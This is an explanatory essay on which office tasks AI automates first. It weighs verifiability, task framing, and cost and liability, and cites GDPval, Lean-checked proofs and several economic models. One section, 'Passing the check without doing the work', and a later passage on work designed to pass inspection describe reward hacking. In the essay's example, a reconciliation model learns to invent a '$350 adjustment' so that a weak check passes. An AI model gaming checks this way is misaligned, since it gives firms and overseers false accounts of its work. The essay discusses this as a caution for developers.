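Across all 894 occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, but much of that comes from physical work, which scores low on both measures. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the digital tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38. It was −0.10 with the exposure ratings made by people instead of GPT-4. The two measures differ mostly on research, engineering and writing, where a language model can save time but the output is hard to verify or the setting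 is hard to simulate.

This disagreement would be a good test of the verifiability view, but nobody has yet compared the index with the tasks that firms actually automate. Language models produced all the ratings from instructions saying that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable results and settings that can be simulated. The index therefore assumes the view is right and shows which jobs that view points to. Two other language models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, but they followed the same instructions. Their agreement shows that the ratings are consistent but doesn't show that they predict automation.

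### The proofs of autumn 2026

The strongest evidence for the view comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step.

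On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. It is hard to think of a better check, because everyone accepts the standard, the program applies it consistently, and a model can try again any number of times. Lean also makes very long proofs usable. Reading Alpöge's proof at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person more than six months.

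These results are strong evidence against the idea that machines need explicit rules. Nobody had a procedure for proving the Riemann hypothesis; if one had existed, anyone could have followed it. The results also suggest that Acemoglu's second condition for an easy task is unnecessary, because the link between a mathematician's choices and a finished proof is complex, yet a clear standard of success was enough. Wei predicted in 2025 that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties. Proofs lack the fifth, since a checker only accepts or rejects them, so AI has done somewhat better than that prediction required.

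The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, was only partly automated. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The proof also doesn't show when the checking helped. A developer can use a checker during training to improve the model, or afterwards to reject wrong answers to a particular problem. Wei's example of the second use is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeated guessing and checking. It can search for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, and the solution doesn't have to help with any other problem. For most office work, a firm needs a system that can also handle later cases, such as next month's reconciliation.

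### Verifiability or plentiful data?

Mathematics and programming are easy to check, but they also have an enormous amount of written material. A single collection of mathematics problems, the one Bay and Yearick used, contains 215,608 of them. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, often with its tests, whereas few firms publish their bank reconciliations. AI laboratories could start on mathematics and code straight away, and their own staff could judge the results. The supply of data and expertise therefore probably explains some of the rapid progress in these fields.

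Farboodi and colleagues write that where AI can't yet do a task and there is no existing supply of training examples, the industry pays lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce them. They regard this as a "cold start" problem that developers will eventually overcome. Until then, two equally verifiable tasks could be automated years apart because only one has a public record.

The early history of language models also fits the data explanation better. ChatGPT could write a decent letter well before it could reliably do long multiplication. A computer can instantly check a multiplication, which has one right answer. People disagree about what makes a good letter, but there were plenty of letters to imitate. Writers were among the most exposed workers in Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings, while Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink put writers below the median for reinforcement learning once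 they counted only digital tasks.

Karpathy could reply that imitation produces drafts that someone still has to edit, and that only practice with checked results produces work that nobody needs to redo. That defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because verifiability would then predict which tasks AI comes to do best rather than which it can do first.

### Passing the check without doing the work

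Training rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the developer wanted. In the earlier example, the program compared each attempt with an accountant's matches. Suppose the developer uses a simpler check that tests only whether the bank and ledger balances agree at the end. The bank shows $48,210 and the ledger shows $48,560. The $350 difference is a customer's payment that the firm has recorded but the bank has not yet credited.

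A model can pass by finding that payment or by adding a line that reads "adjustment, $350". Both attempts score 1, so training makes both more likely. Since inventing an adjustment is easier and works every month, the model will probably come to do that most of the time. The developer can forbid unexplained adjustments, but the model may then learn to wrongly attribute the difference to another genuine entry.

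Kargwal warns that a model can score better on the check in this way, and advises developers to test it separately on cases they kept out of training. Those cases also need a better check, because an invented adjustment will pass again if the developer looks only at the balances.

A model can also pass by luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that standard GRPO gives the most weight to a success when successes are rare, even if the model reached the right answer by chance. If only one of 16 attempts passes, its weight is +3.87, compared with +1.73 each when four pass. A single lucky guess on a hard case can therefore strongly influence what the model learns.

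Guessing is more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. A refund decision is usually yes or no, so a model that ignores the policy could still be right about half the time. A full reconciliation requires many matches, and guessing will rarely get them all right. Guessing is even less likely to produce a valid Lean proof, because Lean checks every step. This is another reason to be careful about extending the results in mathematics to office work, where a check often covers only the final answer.

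In *LLM verification*, the economist Cunningham (2025) expects machine checking to spread from proofs and code to all other knowledge work. A document would come with a checklist showing that several language models had found its facts accurate, its argument consistent and its central idea new. If this happens, many more tasks will become verifiable, although a language model's opinion that an idea is new is much weaker evidence than a Lean check of a proof. Such checks would not by themselves show whether training on these graded criteria works.

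Someone also has to decide what goes on the checklist. Alperen Keles, whose writing on verification Wei recommends, argues that a machine checks only what a person chose to test, and that two people would write different tests for the same software. Yates notes that even in mathematics, experts have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, they could compare it with a statement that mathematicians agreed on long ago. A manager who asks for a report on why sales are falling has no such statement, and has to work out what a good answer would contain before anyone can write a test for it.

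## The view that work inside a defined frame goes first

Dan Shipper, co-founder and chief executive of Every, argues in the May 2026 essay *After Automation* that AI agents take over the "stable, repeatable, well-framed layer of work", while people keep deciding what the problem is, what a good answer would contain and whether the result is good enough. The company sells AI products, including an email program, and trains other companies to use AI, so Shipper has a commercial interest in the idea that skilled people become more valuable when they use AI.

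On this view, language models learn from finished work, such as code, articles and closed support tickets, so anyone who can write a prompt can easily produce the kinds of work that skilled people have done before. More people then attempt work they couldn't do before. At Every, for example, operations staff write code and engineers draft articles. Because everyone uses the same few models, much of the output looks alike and only roughly fits the situation. An expert then has to fix it or build a system that catches the problems. A colleague of Shipper's calls this way of working a "sandwich", in which a person sets the task, an agent does it, and a person judges the result.

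Shipper concludes that more automation creates more work for experts, but the evidence is thin. In *Transcript*, an interview about the essay, Shipper says that the company Every has grown from four people to around 30 since GPT-3, an early language model. But a young company with rising sales usually hires people whether or not it uses AI. The claim that work inside a defined frame is automated first doesn't depend on that conclusion, and the idea behind it is much older than Every.

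### Simon and Gigerenzer

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI research, tried to pin down what makes a problem "well structured". Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gave six conditions, which amount to the following:

- A machine can test any proposed solution against a definite standard.
- The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every stage in between in a fixed set of terms.
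- Those terms also cover every move the solver might consider.
- They cover anything the solver might learn about the problem along the way.
- If the work affects the outside world, the description predicts the effects accurately.
- All of this takes a practical amount of computing and searching.

An architect designing an original house has none of this at the start. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, and most of the other requirements emerge during the work. But the architect divides the house into parts, and each part becomes much better defined. The heating system, for example, has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, given how quickly the walls lose heat.

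Simon concluded that problems in the world are usually ill structured until somebody prepares them for a solver. This supports Shipper's point that people do a lot of work before the AI starts. But Simon saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason why AI should be limited to the well-structured ones. The architect fills the gaps in a problem by recalling the right facts and requirements at the right moment, and Simon thought a program with a large enough memory could do the same.

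Simon also argued that solving a problem can be hard even after someone has structured it. If structuring were the real thinking and solving were the easy part, as some people claimed, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. Yet someone reconciling a year of accounts still has work to do after January. Reuse is a difficulty for Shipper, though, because if one person can define a task once and an agent can then repeat it for years, defining tasks may not keep many people busy.

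Simon's conditions are stricter than Shipper's view requires. Simon noted that even proving a theorem can be ill structured, since a mathematician may need ideas that nobody supplied at the start. AI has now proved theorems of that kind, so if a frame had to meet all six conditions, the view would already be wrong. It is more plausible on the looser definition of a frame, which leaves the method open.

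The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is known for a similar claim, that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations. He argues that logic and probability theory can't find the best solution when the odds are unknown, the problem is ill defined or there are several goals, and that people do well to use heuristics, or rules of thumb, in those cases. Founding Fuel's *Gigerenzer's simple rules* (2017) sums up the advice as using complex models for known risks and simple rules when the environment keeps changing.

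This helps Shipper less than it may seem to, because a simple rule is easy to program, so a task that a complex model does badly might go to a simpler machine rather than to a person. Stability is also different from having a frame. A trader can receive exact instructions for an order in a market that changes by the minute, and a request like "tell me what's wrong with our filing system" is vague even if the filing system hasn't changed in ten years.

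### An audit with most of the decisions already made

Shipper's best example comes from *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour.

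In the task that Shipper examines, the model receives a spreadsheet of a bank's financial-crime risk metrics. It has to choose a sample of rows for an auditor to test. The prompt settles a great deal in advance:

| What an auditor would otherwise have to decide | What the prompt says |
|---|---|
| Which figures to audit | The financial-crime metrics for the second and third quarters of 2024 |
| How much certainty the sample should give | 90% confidence, with a tolerable error rate of 10% |
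| How big a change is suspicious | More than 20% between the quarters, with emphasis on the largest changes |
| Which parts of the bank have a bad record | Five named entities, including a cash business in Italy |
| Where else the risk is high | Two named metrics, two lines of business and three countries |
| Whether rows of zeros matter | Include them if both quarters are zero |
| How widely to spread the sample | Across all divisions and subdivisions |
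| What to hand in | A new spreadsheet with the marked rows on one tab and the sample-size workings on another |

The model still has to do the arithmetic, apply the criteria and lay out the result. But someone who understands auditing has already made most of the difficult choices. Shipper calls this "smuggled intelligence".

Some of what the prompt supplies is information rather than judgement. The spreadsheet doesn't show that the Italian business had caused trouble before, but an agent with access to earlier audit reports could look it up. Choosing 20% as the threshold for a suspicious change is closer to pure judgement, because no document contains the right answer.

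Even this prompt leaves a gap. It doesn't say how to calculate the sample size, and two standard methods give very different answers. One treats the 10% as a margin of error around an unknown error rate. With 1.645 as the multiplier for 90% confidence and 0.5 as the most cautious guess at the error rate, the sample needs 68 rows:

1.645² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 67.7

The other method uses a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of containing at least one error if a tenth of all rows are wrong. That takes 22 rows, because 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Both calculations ignore the size of the spreadsheet. The model has to choose a method, so it defines part of the frame itself.

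### What the GDPval scores show

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. Patwardhan and colleagues put the win rate at 39.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shipper reports that the leading models had reached about 85% by May 2026.

A newer model doesn't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own adaptation of GDPval and scores models with Elo ratings. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each one.

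A defined frame may help AI take over a task early, but it isn't enough. All the GDPval tasks came with detailed instructions, so having a frame can't explain why scores rose so much in two years, or why the 2025 models did better on tasks of under two hours than on longer ones. When Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost to the experts, the most common reason was that they failed to follow the instructions.

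GDPval is also a poor test of whether AI needs a defined frame, because almost all of its tasks come with one. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that finding out what to work on is often a large part of a real job. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to write. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts.

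### A frame without a score

A task can have a complete frame and still be hard to verify. Suppose a manager wants a summary of a 40-page supply contract. The company's template has five headings (parties, term, price, termination and main risks) and a 300-word limit. The writer knows what to read, what to produce and when to stop. A program can check the headings and the word count, but not whether the summary covers the right risks. Two experienced lawyers might choose different risks, and there is no answer key to check their choices against.

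Much of GDPval falls well short of Wei's standard that everyone should agree which solutions are good. When two experts judged the same pair of documents, they agreed only 71% of the time. Graders considered structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy. Yet AI went from losing most of these comparisons to winning or tying about 85% of them.

This is probably the best evidence that AI can do framed work early even when nobody can score it objectively. It doesn't prove that the frame was the cause, because the models also had plenty of reports, presentations and spreadsheets to imitate, as they did with letters.

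The trading book is the reverse case, with a score in money but no settled frame. Someone who thinks frames matter most therefore expects the trading book and the lawsuit to come last among the six office tasks. The bank reconciliation, the refund, the tax return and the nondisclosure agreement all have frames, so they should go earlier. The view doesn't rank these four, which makes it less precise than its rivals. Its one distinctive prediction is that AI will take over the review of nondisclosure agreements about as early as refunds, although lawyers can't agree on a score for it.

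### Work that nobody can frame in advance

People could in principle write a frame for the lawsuit by asking the client enough questions. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that this is impossible for some computer work because the work is too closely tied to institutions and relationships. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge of a particular situation. Li's main example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The patient may not know what "quality of life" means to them until they discuss it. Nobody can put this knowledge in a prompt beforehand because it forms during the conversation.

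Li separates this from know-how that AI can gradually absorb but that is hard to write down, such as an engineer's familiarity with one company's servers. Li's test is whether people lack information or disagree about what it means. More data helps only when they lack information. For example, a new law might forbid lenders to cause "unjustified disparate impact" on protected groups, without defining "unjustified". An AI system can calculate dozens of measures of fairness, but many of them conflict, and the law doesn't specify which one applies.

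According to Li, five characteristics make digital work resistant to automation:

- Nobody can undo the consequences.
- The main difficulty lies in trust, persuasion or other relations between people.
- The rules are too vague or contested to settle new cases.
- Opponents adapt to whatever the system does.
- A particular person has to answer for the result.

The most resistant tasks have at least three of these characteristics. Li supports the list with philosophy, social theory and case studies rather than an experiment that compares tasks with and without each characteristic. Some of the examples also show that a single characteristic can be a weak barrier to automation. Li names spam filtering as a task that AI handles well, even though spammers constantly adapt to filters.

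Accountability is a different sort of obstacle from the others. Li describes signing a simple tax return as computationally trivial, but someone must sign it under penalty of perjury. That explains why a firm would keep a person involved, but not whether AI can prepare the return. A vague fairness law makes it hard to say what a correct result would be. Putting both obstacles in one category mixes what AI can do with what a firm may let it do.

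Li accepts that tasks can leave the resistant category and says that simple tax preparation largely has. Li considers the category itself permanent, because societies will always have contested rules and people who must answer for decisions. That may be true, but a firm can't use it to predict which of today's resistant tasks will still be resistant in five years.

### Plotting novelty against verifiability

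Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a mathematical model of how much work people still have to do when they use AI. It divides a task into many small decisions. A decision is novel if the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. The total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

E is the number of decisions and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share that are novel. Each novel decision takes the person one unit of effort to specify. The other three terms are the average effort per decision spent checking the AI's output, correcting it and dividing the task into pieces. In this model, a task that is twice as long takes twice as much human effort. Better AI shrinks the numbers in the brackets, but effort still grows in proportion to the task's length unless all four fall to zero.

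Liang then adds verifiability, v, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a machine can check the output. One version of the model gives the human effort per decision as

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

The table applies this formula to Liang's four kinds of work, using illustrative values of 0.05 for low novelty, 0.8 for high novelty, 0.1 for low verifiability and 0.9 for high verifiability.

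| Work | Novelty | Verifiability | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug fix | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Standard report | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| New algorithm with a set of tests | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Product strategy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The standard report needs less human effort than the new algorithm, even though the algorithm is far easier to check. That would support Shipper's view, but it depends on constants that Liang chose. If the checking constant were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the report would need more effort than the algorithm (0.34 versus 0.27).

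This is a theoretical model. In Liang's simulations, human effort rose in proportion to the size of the task, but the simulations only apply the model's assumptions. Liang acknowledges that this result comes from assuming that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a constant share of decisions are novel. The paper also cites studies of programmers that fit the model, but none of them measured ν, so they can't show that novelty was the reason for their results.

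A task can also lack a defined frame without being novel. An accountant who asks for "the usual month-end report" has specified almost nothing, but an agent that can see the last twelve reports can work out what to produce. This suggests an improvement to Shipper's view, since what matters may be whether the AI can infer the parts of the frame that a request leaves out. Developers are working on this. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model uses context to fill routine gaps in its instructions and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome.

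### Could anything refute the view?

Suppose an agent learns to choose which metrics the bank should audit. Shipper could say the frame was "choose which metrics to audit". If an agent later plans the whole year's audits, Shipper could say the frame was "plan this year's audits". Anyone can describe any success this way afterwards, because an agent always starts from some instruction. If we identify frames that way, we can't use the view to predict which tasks AI will automate next.

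Shipper comes close to accepting this in the interview. Shipper says that any claim that people can do something AI can't will turn out to be wrong, because once someone has specified the task, a model can improve at it. That leaves the part of human work that nobody can fully put into words. Simon had seen the difficulty with ideas like this. It is almost impossible to prove that a category is empty when it is defined by what it excludes, as "ill structured" is, since it means "not well structured". Simon compared the category to unidentified flying objects.

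Shipper predicts that once AI does well on a benchmark, people will change the frame and scores will fall back towards zero. In a recent example of scores falling back, the best model scored 12% on a benchmark that *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced in November. But Kan, Megalaa and Patel chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They didn't set out to make the instructions vaguer. Low scores on a new test can mean that the work is harder, so they don't show that models failed for lack of a frame.

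Testing the view requires defining in advance what counts as a frame. In the audit, for example, some agents could receive the full prompt. Others could receive only a broad goal, such as "find out whether we can trust our financial-crime metrics", along with the bank's files and permission to question its staff. Human auditors would do the job under both conditions, and other auditors would compare the results without knowing who had produced them. Shipper's view implies that the agents would match the human auditors when given the full prompt but fall well behind when given only the goal, and that this gap would persist as models improved. If agents closed the gap, the view would be wrong, even if its defenders then argued that the broad goal was a frame too.

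Results from games suggest that at least part of the gap could close quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserved its reasoning between steps, and 62.7% without it. But the designer of each game had already decided what counts as winning. Working out what a bank wants from an audit is probably harder, because its managers may disagree or may not have thought about it.

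Shipper argues that even if agents can choose their own frames, "the frame is not the framer". A very capable AI would still choose frames to serve a goal that someone had given it, such as selling more from a web page or finding new scientific ideas. Because AI companies want obedient products, Shipper expects them to keep building systems that wait for a person to say what matters.

Shipper's reply doesn't answer the objection. The owner of a company may tell the staff only to increase sales, leaving them to decide what to investigate, what to build and when it is finished, so the owner doesn't do all the framing. If agents took over everything the staff do, the owner would still set the goal, but AI would have automated almost all the work, including most of the decisions that Shipper expects experts to keep. His reply is about who is in charge, and it could be correct even if very few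 people still had framing work to do.

Liang gives a better reason to expect people to stay involved. Someone who tells an agent to "turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year" might reject an app that is legally doubtful, or one whose income collapses after six months, even though the instruction sounds complete. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal, and a longer project gives them more occasions to do so. Researchers could test this by counting how often people step in as projects get longer. Liang says the claim would be weaker if an agent learned so much during a project that fewer and fewer of its decisions needed a person.

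## The view that costs and liability decide

On this view, a firm gives AI a task it can do once that costs less than paying a person, whether or not the task has rules, a score or a defined frame. The firm has to pay for the AI, for somebody to check its work and for the mistakes that get through. Liability determines how much of the damage from those mistakes the firm has to pay for.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking whether it did the task properly.

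### Two costs and four zones

Their model has a simple formula for each cost:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to check = expert's pay × time until a mistake shows / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but doesn't lower the cost to check, which depends on people and on how long mistakes stay hidden. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but a start-up investor may wait years to learn that a choice was wrong. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, even if the checking takes only an hour, because someone is responsible for the outcome throughout. An experienced expert can often spot trouble sooner, but if experts with twice the experience charge more than twice as much, hiring them makes checking more expensive.

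In this model, AI is cheap for a task if it costs less than the worker it would replace. Checking is affordable if it costs less than the most a firm would pay for it. These two tests give four zones. The examples are illustrative, and some could change zones as AI improves.

| Zone | Is AI cheap? | Is checking affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching bank entries to the ledger |
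| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a codebase too large for anyone to review line by line |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Finding a buyer for a struggling company |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-ups to fund |

As computing gets cheaper, finding a buyer could move into the safe zone, while choosing start-ups would move into the runaway zone. Tasks can also leave the safe zone, because people learn to check work by doing it. In the simplest version of the model, if people do half as much routine work and don't replace it with other practice, their stock of experience eventually halves, and checking costs twice as much at the same rate of pay.

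Catalini and colleagues say that some AI products caught on first because their output was easy to check. A person can check chat, images and short pieces of code in seconds. That fits their argument, but plentiful training data could also explain why these products caught on first.

Finished work can be hard to check even when the task is easy to score in training, and vice versa. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is easy to score in training because a bank has thousands of old loans with known outcomes. But when AI assesses a new loan, the bank may not find out for five years whether it was right. An email drafted in a manager's own style has no objective score, yet the manager can read it in ten seconds and know whether to send it.

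### Pricing one task

Suppose a person does a task for $60 and never makes a mistake, while AI does it for $2 but gets it wrong 5% of the time. If each mistake costs the firm $1,000, the AI costs an average of $2 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $52 per task, which is less than the person. At $5,000 per mistake, the AI's average cost rises to $252, and the person is cheaper.

A check that catches 90% of the mistakes cuts the share of work that goes out wrong to 0.5%. With $5,000 mistakes, the expected loss falls from $250 to $25. If the check costs $10, the total is $2 + $10 + $25 = $37, and the AI is again the cheaper option. If the check costs $40, the total is $67, and the firm should keep the person.

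| Who does the task | A mistake costs $1,000 | A mistake costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | $60 | $60 |
| AI, unchecked | $52 | $252 |
| AI with a $10 check | $17 | $37 |
| AI with a $40 check | $47 | $67 |

The AI is equally capable in every row. When a mistake costs $5,000, the AI replaces the person only if the check costs less than $33. The table leaves out the cost of correcting a mistake once someone has caught it. Having a person redo those cases at $60 each would add $2.70 to each checked total and change none of the results.

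The assumptions that the person makes no mistakes and that AI doesn't improve matter more. If a mistake costs $5,000, the work of a person who got 2% of cases wrong would cost $160, more than even AI with the expensive check. At an error rate of 1%, unchecked AI would cost $52, less than a person who made no mistakes. The error rate is one of the main things that determine costs, so costs don't replace capability as an explanation.

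Unlike the other three views, this one predicts that a firm that cares about costs will hand small refunds to AI before large ones, even when the policy, the score and the frame are the same. Suppose AI wrongly approves 5% of refund requests. Those errors cost an average of $1.50 per request on $30 purchases, which is less than a few minutes of a clerk's time, but $150 per request on $3,000 purchases.

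Among the six office tasks, small refunds and the bank reconciliation would probably come first. The nondisclosure agreement could follow, if checking the AI's changes takes a lawyer much less time than making them. The corporate tax return would come later than the rule-based view suggests, because a mistake can bring penalties and someone has to take responsibility for it. A firm might let AI trade small sums early but take longer to let it manage the whole book. The lawsuit still comes last, since settling it badly can be very expensive.

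### How often the task comes up

The $60 example left out the setup cost. Suppose the firm has to spend $50,000 to connect the AI to its systems and test it on old cases. With the $10 check and $5,000 mistakes, each task saves $23, so the firm needs about 2,170 tasks to recover the money. That takes under six weeks if the firm does the task 20,000 times a year, but almost 11 years if it does the task 200 times a year, by which time the system will be obsolete.

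Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, built fixed costs like these into an economic model and applied it to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They ran an experiment to estimate how the cost of adapting a vision model rises with the accuracy a task needs. In their results, scale accounts for about 63% of the differences between tasks in how well AI competes with workers on cost. An earlier draft, from March 2026, put the share at roughly three-quarters, so the figure depends on details of the model. They project that 23% of firms will have automated vision tasks by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. Large firms automate first because they do each task more often.

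Accuracy adds to the fixed cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied 420 vision tasks and surveyed 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task must be done. They found that going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. It is therefore often cheapest, even in the long run, for AI to do part of a task and a person to finish it. If each firm had to develop its own system, automation would be worth the cost for only about 11% of the work on these tasks, measured by wages, and most of that automation would be partial. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves every firm that does the same task.

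These results probably overstate how much scale matters for office work. A vision system often needs separate training for each task, while a firm can rent a language model that can already read contracts and write code. The firm still has to connect the model to its software, test it and decide who may see which data. But if a general-purpose agent needs little preparation, even a task that comes up 20 times a year may be worth automating.

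### Neighbouring steps

A worker who checks a finished report may not check every step that went into it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps, each roughly what O\*NET calls a task. AI can do several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and a person checks only the output of the last one. If the output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected cost of the chain is

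cost of one attempt / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The cost of one attempt is the time a person spends giving the instructions and checking the final output. Each q is the chance that the AI gets the corresponding step right.

They give an example with three steps, in units of a worker's time:

| Step | Done by a person | One AI attempt, if checked on its own | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
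| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, only the third should go to AI. AI succeeds at the second step only 30% of the time, so getting it done costs 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7 on average, compared with 6 for a person. With people doing the first two steps, the total is 35.4. If AI instead does all three steps, retrying until the end result passes the worker's check, the average cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. This is cheaper than giving the second step to a person, because someone would then have to do the first step by hand or check it separately, at a cost of about 25.

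If this is right, one firm could give a task to AI while another leaves the same task to a person, because different steps come before and after it. The order of the steps can also matter more than how many of them suit AI. In another example, a job has four steps, two of which suit AI. If those two are apart, the firm does best to use no AI, at a cost of 28. If they are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to 24.2.

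Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The tasks people used Claude for clustered in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. That is a sizeable difference, since the overall rate was about 13%. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

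They also used a catalogue of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. Processes whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used less AI, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. The O\*NET data showed no clear effect of this kind.

This is moderate evidence for the theory. The results are correlations, and neighbouring tasks may both be automated because they resemble each other. The records also don't show whether anyone skipped the checks in between, which is where the savings are supposed to come from. The model assumes that the final check always reveals a failure, but a well-written sales report based on the wrong month's data could easily pass.

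### Is checking easier than doing?

The approach depends on checking an answer taking much less effort than producing it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the extreme example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Unreliable AI would be very useful for a task like that, because ruling out a wrong answer takes almost no time.

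In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that such examples are misleading. They come from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier than doing in general. Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

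The most practical reply is that the person checking can refuse work that is hard to check. If nobody can tell whether a program will stop, the manager can send it back to the programmer and ask for a simpler one or for a proof that it stops. Offices already do something similar. An accountant can require the AI to link every matched entry to a document, which makes the reconciliation much quicker to review.

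Another commenter points out that delegation doesn't require perfect checking. People catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it takes to commit it, though they miss a lot of it. This fits the $60 example, where a check that missed a tenth of the mistakes was still worth having.

Confirming a particular mistake is much easier than establishing that there are none. If someone claims that a contract summary leaves out a penalty clause, a lawyer can check in a minute. To be sure that the summary leaves out nothing important, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which may be most of the work of writing the summary. One commenter notes that repeatedly finding and fixing flaws doesn't solve this, because nobody knows when the last flaw is gone.

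Reviewing work is even harder if the work is designed to pass inspection. It can be easier to write secure software than to confirm that someone else's is secure, because the reviewer has to search all of it for a single weakness that an attacker may have hidden. Reviewers could face the same problem with AI that learned to pass a check during training, like the reconciliation model that invented a $350 adjustment.

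Wentworth's argument therefore doesn't refute the cost view, but it does mean that a firm can't assume a check will be cheap just because the task was expensive. The cost of a check depends on the kind of mistake the firm is looking for, and checks for omissions will often be expensive.

### Workers who check badly

The discussion so far assumes that the firm decides whether to check AI's work, but in practice the decision often falls to a worker, who may have different interests. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The employer judges the outcome but doesn't control which option the worker chooses.

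In the illustrative settings, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Consider a worker who can't spot the AI's mistakes and who spends 2 points of effort doing the task by hand. Using the AI lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points from the extra mistakes but saves 2 points of effort, and so is better off. The employer loses 2.6 points from the extra mistakes and gains only 0.6 from the saved effort, because it bears 30% of the burden of that effort.

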